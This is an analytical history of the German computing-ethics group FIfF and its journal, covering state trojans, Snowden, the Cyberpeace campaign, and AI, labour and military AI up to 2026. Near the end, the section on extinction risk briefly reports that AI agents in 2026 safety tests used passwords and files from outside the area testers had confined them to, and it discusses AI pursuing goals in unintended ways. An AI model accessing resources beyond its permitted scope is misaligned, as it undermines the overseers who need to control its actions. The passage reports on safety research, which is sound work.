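He did not expect self-interest to settle the matter. In 2009, after years of American refusal, the United States and Russia had begun talks on limiting military use of the internet, but reports of the first meetings mostly described disagreements. He wrote that politicians seemed to have understood the need for an agreement, but it was unclear whether they could reach one before a major disaster happened. Meanwhile, he wanted more specialists in civilian security teams. Germany's national cyber defence centre had opened in 2011 with ten staff, and he complained that the growing number of such centres mainly gave the same few experts more meetings to attend.

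### The state trojan

In October 2011, internet activists meeting in Hamburg learned that the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had analysed a state trojan. According to Hügel's letter to the members, the trojan could intercept calls and messages on the suspect's own device, before encryption or after decryption. It could also take screenshots and send them to the authorities, and download further functions that would let its operators read or change any file. The club also found serious security flaws through which outsiders could have gained access to the device.

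Hügel judged these functions by the Constitutional Court's ruling of 27 February 2008, which had created a basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems. In his account, only the interception of communications was constitutional. In a Bavarian case, a court in Landshut had already accepted the interception but not the screenshots that investigators had received from the suspect's computer every thirty seconds. Bavaria's interior ministry replied that it took a different legal view. One German state after another then had to admit to secret computer searches.

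In her commentary, Boedicker called the affair "state trespass" and the authorities lawbreakers. She accepted that they might intercept dangerous people's encrypted communications in exceptional cases, but said they must never search or manipulate a computer. The 2008 ruling was less strict. It permitted secret access to a whole computer if a judge approved and there was evidence of a concrete danger to life, liberty or the foundations of the state. For ordinary interception, it required technical and legal safeguards to confine the software to communications in progress. A program that could load any further function was not confined in this way, so the journal's verdict holds even under the court's looser standard. The club's analysis showed what the software could do, but the Landshut case is the only example in these articles of what investigators had done with it.

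The next issue of FIfF-Kommunikation had a less indignant tone. In it, the computer scientist Felix Freiling examined the conditions under which such software could be lawful. The editors also reprinted an interview with an officer of Bavaria's domestic intelligence service and admitted that readers might find this surprising.

### Snowden

The first reports based on Edward Snowden's documents appeared on 6 June 2013. Hügel (2018) recalls in *5 Jahre Snowden-Enthüllungen* that the summer issue was already finished. The autumn issue, FIfF-Kommunikation's *Weltweite Datenausspähung* (2013), therefore has an unplanned second theme alongside education. Sara Stadler, who worked in FIfF's office, compiled a chronology from press reports. It covers XKeyscore, an NSA program for searching internet traffic, and cooperation between the NSA and Germany's foreign intelligence service. According to one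 entry, which could have come from the journal's early years, the NSA had apparently monitored calls in Washington because a program confused the city's area code, 202, with Egypt's country code, 20.

The most substantial argument in the issue comes from Oliver Degner (2013), in *Die NSA, die Bespitzelung und die Ethik*. He begins by conceding, as many FIfF members would not have, that states need services like the NSA to protect them against attacks through networks. He also blames citizens for some of their exposure, citing a survey in which only 19 per cent used encryption software. But he rejects the collection of everyone's data without suspicion. Using Kant's ethics, he argues that people could hardly want others to record, analyse and pass on their data in this way.

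Kant's test is slightly different. It asks whether the person acting could want everyone to follow the same rule. Some people would also accept the recording in return for safety, so Degner needs to show that it does not make them safer. He borrows an argument from Peter Schaar, then Germany's data protection commissioner. Germany had come first in an international ranking of privacy in 2006 and had less crime than countries with weaker protection, which would be odd if privacy hindered the police. But this comparison proves very little, because crime rates depend on many other things.

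His calculation of scale is more useful. The NSA checked a suspect's contacts, their contacts and sometimes a third circle. Using an average of 342 Facebook friends, Degner calculates that three circles would take in about 40 million people for a single suspect (342 × 342 × 342). The true figure would be much lower, because friends share friends and the NSA would not count every Facebook friend as a contact, but even one per cent would be 400,000 people, nearly all of them innocent.

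Degner adds the case of Daniel Bangert from Griesheim, who jokingly invited people on Facebook to a walk to a nearby NSA site. The American military police alerted their German colleagues, who came to Bangert's door. This small incident supports Degner's fear that surveillance makes people careful about what they say, and it does so better than any of his statistics.

### The demands for Cyberpeace

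FIfF's campaign grew out of both cyberwar and surveillance. Sylvia Johnigk and Kai Nothdurft had ended an article on cyberwarfare in the first issue of 2012 with a set of demands, which the editors invited readers to discuss and develop. On 9 June 2013, three days after the first Snowden reports, members refounded the working group on armament and computing, known as RUIN. In October the annual conference in Siegen took place under the title "Cyberpeace", and the members' meeting there adopted a catalogue of demands. The motion, which FIfF-Kommunikation had printed beforehand, contained twelve:

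- States publicly renounce first strikes with cyber weapons.
- They neither develop nor use offensive cyber weapons.
- A "digital Geneva Convention" makes attacks on vital services such as electricity, water and health care a war crime.
- States recognise a right to civil disobedience and protest online.
- Economic interests, such as breaches of intellectual property rights, are no reason for war.
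- Nobody answers a cyberattack with conventional weapons.
- Authorities, companies and citizens must disclose security flaws.
- Operators of critical infrastructure secure it themselves instead of calling for the military.
- Such systems need competent, transparent testing before they may operate.
- Critical infrastructure becomes less networked and less centralised.
- Politicians distinguish clearly between cyberwar, cyberterrorism, cybercrime, ethical hacking and protest.
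- Parliament controls cybersecurity strategy.

The ban on offensive weapons is the most ambitious demand and the hardest to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government can hide malicious software on a single disk, and the motion proposes no way to check that another state has stopped writing it. The duty to disclose flaws is more practical, because any country can begin alone and each flaw that a manufacturer fixes leaves attackers with one fewer to use. However, disclosure would also hamper the limited police interception that Hügel and Boedicker had accepted in 2011, because state trojans often enter a device through a flaw that its maker doesn't know about.

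RUIN met in Berlin on 9 February 2014 to turn the catalogue into a campaign, and its report appeared in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Cyberpeace* (2014). The group chose to focus on the link between mass surveillance and drones. In a "signature strike", attackers target people whose behaviour matches a pattern, without establishing who they are. Surveillance supplies the data for the pattern, and the location of a mobile phone can guide the drone. Because the same kind of data can get somebody else killed, even readers who are indifferent to their own privacy have a reason to care about surveillance.

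The report is less convincing where it calls the surveillance a form of cyberwar. Secret services tampered with equipment and software, which comes close to sabotage, but reading emails is espionage, and states have spied on one another in peacetime for centuries. FIfF had just demanded more careful language from politicians. If spying counts as war, a government that discovers spies in its networks gains an argument for striking back, which the campaign wanted to prevent.

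The same issue includes an opposing view. According to Hügel's editorial, Günter Müller argues that personal data are a tradable good and that today's data protection advocates are anachronistic idealists. Hügel expected FIfF's readers to object.

Bernhardt and Ruhmann wrote a column on Cyberpeace for the *Gender und Informatik* issue of FIfF-Kommunikation (2014) that September. According to the *Cyberpeace* page of the 31C3 Public Wiki, Hügel offered the Chaos Computer Club's congress a five-minute talk at the end of the year on the "newly started" campaign, which by then had 14 principles. A FIfF leaflet lists the foundation Stiftung bridge as a sponsor and the club as a partner. In his English slides, *Cyberpeace*, Hügel extends arms control to surveillance technology and calls for communication networks that are secure against surveillance by law. In early 2018 Kreowski was still directing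 readers to the campaign's website, a short film made for FIfF, and Bernhardt and Ruhmann's dossier on information warfare, written for the Cyberpeace issue four years earlier.

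## Artificial intelligence, technology companies and war, 2019 to 2026

FIfF held its 2019 conference under the title *Künstliche Intelligenz als Wunderland* ("artificial intelligence as wonderland"). The themed sections of all four issues of FIfF-Kommunikation from September 2025 to June 2026 deal with artificial intelligence. The editors had ChatGPT draw the cover of the first issue, *KI, Arbeit, Bildung, Frieden* (2025), in the style of Mondrian.

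Most of the contributors are sceptics. Much of what they wrote about AI's abilities was out of date within a year or so. Their arguments about power, responsibility and war have lasted better, because few depend on how capable the models are.

### Rehak's twelve stories

Rainer Rehak's "AI Narrative Breakdown" is the most thorough of these articles. It is also one of the few that had been peer-reviewed, since Rehak first published it at a 2025 conference of the ACM, the American computing society. He examines twelve stories about AI and finds fault with all of them. He also objects to the loose use of the term "AI", which he calls "Zeitgeist AI". A 2022 German report on public administration had found that many projects described as AI used conventional software.

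Some of the stories treat a program as a person. People write that an AI system acts or decides, but Rehak thinks acting requires an intention of one's own, a picture of the situation and responsibility for the result. A program gets its purpose from outside. He dislikes "autonomous" for a similar reason. Engineers used the word for machines with some freedom in how they reached a fixed goal, but the public takes it to mean self-government, so he would call self-driving cars "automated". He also argues that a chatbot cannot lie, because a liar has to know the truth. In his view, complaints should go to the company or authority that runs the system.

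That advice is sound even if his theory of agency is wrong. Rehak compares the questions AI raises for organisations with those raised by cement, differential equations and sniffer dogs. The dog is a better example than he may have intended, because it has its own aims and its handler is still responsible for what it does.

Rehak's account of language models is outdated. Because the models compute a likely next word, he concludes that they contain no knowledge and that truth cannot easily become a criterion for their answers. He calls "general purpose" a misleading marketing term for tools that might help with entertainment, art, programming or mass-producing spam. By late 2026, however, models had proved long-open mathematical conjectures, and computers had checked the proofs step by step. Agents built on them often finished programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more.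 Models still invent facts, so Rehak is right that a reader often has to know the subject to judge an answer.

Rehak's argument about data is stronger. Crime, unlike weather, does not follow physical laws, which is one reason why police software that forecast crime performed so poorly. In some cases, fewer than one prediction in a hundred was correct. Rehak adds that if programmers included the value of the damage in such a forecast, the financial district would become the next crime hot spot. Someone has to decide what to count, and no calculation can make that decision neutral. He goes too far when he writes that social forecasts work only if the future is exactly like the past, since insurers make useful forecasts even though it is not.

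The promise that AI will find solutions above politics fails for the same reason. Nearly everyone agrees that a machine should be repaired before it breaks, so a program can calculate the best time to do it. People agree that pupils should learn more, but not on how. For "better" political decisions, they don't even agree on the goal. They would have to agree on one before a computer could optimise anything, so the promise is circular. If an AI system recommended a city without cars, residents would argue about how its makers had weighed drivers against cyclists.

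Rehak applies this to climate change, where he thinks governments have the information they need but lack the will to act. More efficient cooling can also make data centres cheaper and so lead companies to build more. He accepts that AI has useful applications in this field, but he doesn't consider that a cheaper battery, for example, could make some political decisions easier.

Two more of the stories concern ownership and work. When companies promise to "democratise" AI, Rehak writes, they mean that more businesses can rent it. Control stays with the few firms that can pay for the computers, data and human labour, with much of that labour done in poorer countries. He gives little weight to models that people can run themselves, because users still cannot create one. But people who run a model on their own computer do not need a supplier's permission to keep using it. He points out that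 executives, not AI, cut jobs. He expects work to change gradually, with a few well-paid positions and many worse ones. The last of the twelve stories, in which AI saves or destroys humanity, is discussed below.

### The grey worm

Wolfgang Krieger, who spent much of his career building AI systems, was more dismissive. In FIfF-Kommunikation's *Big Tech und drumherum* (2025), he writes that language models can neither calculate nor arrive at definite statements, and that their errors are inseparable from their strengths. He thought it was too early for companies to consider using them. GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August, and Krieger suspects, without offering evidence, that OpenAI staged the failure to push through a new corporate structure. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 refute his claim about definite statements, and by then AI was writing most of the code at the leading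 AI companies.

Sophia Robyn Merchant's report, which a magazine had turned down before FIfF-Kommunikation published it in March 2026, is more useful because she describes what happened when she used the tools. After a developers' congress in 2024, she wanted to put a learning program in a dinosaur's body and see whether it would discover how the animal had moved. An AI tool gave her a working prototype within a couple of hours, though she had very little idea how the code worked. The prototype was a chain of grey rectangles that wriggled towards a yellow circle representing food.

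She then tried a three-hour video tutorial without AI, copied lines that she didn't understand either, and gave up for months. That changed when she asked ChatGPT precise questions about code she had written herself. She went back to the dinosaur, studied the theory and asked the AI how to structure a program instead of asking for a finished one. She ended up with a simplified dimetrodon that could crawl. She calls AI a "blind instructor" that can teach but should not choose the direction.

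By 2026 engineers were using AI agents to rewrite programs of hundreds of thousands of lines in days or months, so the grey worm is poor evidence of what the tools can now produce. Merchant struggled because she could not judge the result. An engineer who moves an existing program into another language can run the new version and compare it with the old one, but a beginner with a new idea has no earlier version to check against. A better tool may just give her more code that she can't explain.

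Hügel's view in June 2026 already differed from Krieger's. In his letter to the members in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Digitale Souveränität gegen Big Tech und Big Brother* (2026), he calls AI fascinating and useful in many areas, and expects it to massively change how people develop and use software.

### Berger's trillion dollars

Jens Berger, editor-in-chief of the political website NachDenkSeiten, thinks the United States cannot win its bet on AI. The German government had announced 18 billion euros over four years for key industries, including AI. Berger puts American investment in AI over the same period at about four trillion dollars. The chip maker Nvidia was worth 82 billion dollars in 2018 and five trillion in autumn 2025. AI investment accounted for almost 92 per cent of American economic growth that year, according to a press report he cites.

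Much of the money circulates within the industry. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest 100 billion dollars in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. Berger concludes that little can be learned from the industry's sales figures until enough money comes from outside. He calculates that with ChatGPT subscriptions at 25 dollars a month, or 300 dollars a year, the industry would need about 3.5 billion subscribers, close to half of humanity, to recover investments of one trillion dollars a year. It must therefore sell to employers who want to save on wages. At 100,000 dollars per job, a trillion dollars corresponds to ten million jobs.

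Berger sees only two possible outcomes for AI. If it succeeds, he argues, the people who lose their jobs will stop buying things and the economy will fall into crisis. If it fails, the bubble will burst and private pensions will collapse with it.

Rehak had described a scenario in the previous issue in which jobs change slowly and many get worse. Berger's numbers also allow for it. Ten million jobs are roughly six per cent of American employment. Losing them would be painful but would not end consumer demand, and customers abroad would cover part of the cost. His estimate of a trillion a year is also high, since the figures he takes from *The Economist* are half a trillion for 2025 and three trillion in total by the end of 2028. The warning about pensions is harder to dismiss. Ten companies made up 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500 share index, and the top eight were technology companies,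 so a fall in AI shares would hurt savers who never chose to invest in AI.

Krieger's article contains the kind of error that can get into print without referees. Krieger writes that 80 per cent of the profits of the top 500 companies came from AI, which can't be right for a group that includes banks, oil companies and drug makers. Berger, whose article starts on the next page, writes that AI shares had produced 80 per cent of the *growth* in the profits of the S&P 500 companies since ChatGPT appeared.

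### Is it an arms race?

In the same issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, Stefka Schmid, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter summarise their study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They examined whether "arms race" fairly describes how these powers compete over AI. In an arms race, one side's gain is the other's loss, each state acts as a unit, security is the motive and the technology is a weapon.

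They found a poor match, because countries can gain together from common standards and shared research. Companies, ministries and universities work in networks that cross borders, even if governments play this down. Governments also want growth and prestige. Chinese documents mention AI weapons such as "killer bees", but all three powers more often describe AI as a key technology for the whole economy. The three researchers prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race", in which rivals also cooperate.

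They consider the picture of an arms race dangerous because it can help cause one. Politicians who believe in it may put speed before safety and ethics, and they will see little point in arms control for autonomous weapons. This is plausible, but strategy papers are limited evidence for it. Such papers show how governments want to appear, and those cited in the article date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The researchers note that the American state and its industry have moved closer together since 2025.

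Kreowski cites their study in "Kriegsrasseln mit Künstlicher Intelligenz" ("sabre-rattling with AI") but still writes of an arms race in military AI. The two positions are compatible, since armies that buy faster targeting systems because their rivals do are in an arms race in the ordinary sense, whether or not there is one in AI as a whole.

Kreowski's article in FIfF-Kommunikation begins its history of military AI in 1983. That year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a ten-year, 500-million-dollar programme to develop a speech assistant for pilots, a battle-management system for the navy and self-driving vehicles for the army. The programme failed, but Kreowski writes that forty years later all three kinds of system work well.

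Kreowski worries most about the companies behind the newest systems. The Pentagon uses Palantir's Maven Smart System around the world to combine data for military planning. Eric Schmidt, a former chair of the American national commission on AI, founded White Stork to develop fully autonomous drones. In early 2025 the Pentagon began Thunderforge, a project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft to speed up commanders' planning with language models. Kreowski thinks the heads of such companies know how to make money but have little experience of military strategy.

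He doubts that the technology will deliver what they promise, and fears fatal consequences if armies rely on it anyway. He also argues that the danger of war rises if a government merely believes that AI has made it superior. Bernhardt and Ruhmann had made a similar prediction about computers in 1991. This argument applies whether or not the systems work well, so the progress of 2026 does not weaken it.

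In his letter of June 2026, Hügel goes further and describes part of the politics of the technology billionaires as fascist. He relies mainly on a 22-point manifesto from Palantir. According to its fifth point, the question is who will build AI weapons and for what purpose, not whether anyone will build them. The manifesto is good evidence of what Palantir's leaders believe. Hügel also sees its influence in European rearmament, but Russia's war against Ukraine is a more obvious cause.

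### Technology for human ends

The main alternative put forward in the journal is "digital humanism", the view that technology should serve human values and democracy. Researchers at Vienna's technical university adopted a manifesto on it in 2019. In the March 2026 issue, Sarah Spiekermann-Hoff, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, explains how engineers might put it into practice. She compares AI to a Gothic cathedral, which she says needed values, building skill and a shared ethos.

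By 2019, institutions and companies had published at least 84 lists of principles for AI. Spiekermann-Hoff considers them unambitious because most are only about avoiding harm. Her method, value-based engineering, has three phases. Developers first ask the people a system would affect whether it is feasible and acceptable. They then examine its benefits and harms, its long-term effect on character and the universal values it affects. Finally, they turn the chosen values into technical requirements. A car may need thousands of these. She reports that the method uncovers ten times as many risks as ordinary procedures. That figure comes from a study she co-wrote, and she led the development of the international standard based on the method.

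Spiekermann-Hoff was one of sixteen people from thirteen fields who wrote ten rules for the ethos, modelled on the Ten Commandments. One rule is not to attribute humanity to machines, and another is to prevent the concentration of power. The rules may help a developer who already wants to behave well, but they give a company no reason to accept lower profits, although Spiekermann-Hoff names profit as the main obstacle. The cathedrals are also a less comforting model than she suggests, since part of the vault at Beauvais collapsed in 1284. But she takes AI's abilities more seriously than Krieger does, and compares AI to fire.

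An article by Christian Heck, Wolfgang Hofkirchner, Kreowski and Margita Zallmann in the same issue connects digital humanism with Cyberpeace. Many people in the campaign now want it to cover all military computing, because armed forces increasingly combine network attacks with drones and other weapons. Hofkirchner would judge any technology by whether it helps humanity survive, gives everyone a good life and protects nature. He gives priority to technology for peace.

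He cites the peace movement of the 1980s as proof that protest can succeed, writing that it defeated the plan to station American missiles. But the missiles began arriving in late 1983, and the United States withdrew them only after its 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union.

A civil clause is a more modest measure. It commits a whole university to peaceful topics, which Kreowski recommended in 1986 as a personal choice. In the second issue of 2025, Heck wrote about the clause that his own institution, Cologne's academy of media arts, adopted in December 2024. Such clauses still face the old difficulty that much research has both civilian and military uses.

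### Who is sovereign?

The June 2026 issue is about reducing dependence on large technology companies. Its editors printed both sides of a public dispute over whether Germany can achieve digital sovereignty. Claudia Plattner, president of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), warns of "cyber dominance", meaning that manufacturers can keep permanent access to their customers' systems and data. She proposes promoting innovation while strengthening sovereignty. Miriam Seyffahrt of the Open Source Business Alliance criticises the BSI for cooperating with big American cloud companies.

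Part of the answer depends on what sovereignty means. Hardly any state can do without foreign technology, but many could make sure they can replace a supplier. Thilo Weichert illustrates why this matters with the International Criminal Court, whose staff and their families could no longer pay with PayPal and other American services after the United States imposed sanctions on the court. A supplier could exert this power by ending its service, without secret access to anyone's data.

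Anne Mollen asks in FIfF-Kommunikation who the sovereign is supposed to be. A state that runs its own servers can still spy on its citizens. According to other articles in the issue, the federal government has approved storing people's communications data whether or not they are suspected of a crime, and the new coalition in Baden-Württemberg plans to use AI-based face recognition.

### Extinction and Gaza

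In May 2023 well-known AI researchers and the heads of large AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that called for giving priority to the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. Kreowski objects that the signatories do not explain how an AI system would develop plans to do this and obtain the means to carry them out. He suspects that they want to distract from the real problems. Rehak expects AI neither to save humanity nor to wipe it out. Contributors to these issues therefore mention loss of control over advanced AI mainly to reject the idea, and worry more about forged texts and images, opaque decisions, surveillance, exploited workers, energy use, the power of a few companies and war.

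A single sentence can hardly explain a mechanism, but researchers had described several elsewhere. None of them requires a conscious or malicious machine. A program may pursue the goal people gave it in ways they did not want. Rehak's own definition of technical autonomy, a fixed goal with some freedom in the means, allows for this, and he asks readers to keep in mind whether complex systems can be controlled. In safety tests in 2026, AI agents used passwords and files from outside the area to which testers had confined them. This is far from extinction, but it partly answers Kreowski's question about initiative, which his suspicion about motives does not answer. FIfF itself began with the fear that a computer error could start a nuclear war that nobody wanted.

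Kreowski cites Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza, as his example of what AI already does in war. He writes that the army used it to identify tens of thousands of suspected Hamas members largely automatically and to find their homes. The results then went automatically into attack planning, he says, and the army accepted up to 100 additional deaths. His source is an April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine* by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. Kreowski omits Abraham's distinction between attacks on senior commanders, for which the army accepted about 100 additional deaths, and attacks on ordinary members, for which it accepted 15 or 20.

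He also omits the army's reply. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its databases only helped analysts, who had to examine each target themselves. Abraham's sources said this examination often took about twenty seconds and mainly established that the target was a man.

The same issue of FIfF-Kommunikation contains the Potsdam Appeal on autonomous weapons, a declaration by 34 professors from 21 countries. When it appeared, states had been discussing such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than ten years without agreeing on binding rules. A ban only on weapons that attack without a human decision would not cover Lavender as Abraham describes it, because an officer still approved each target.
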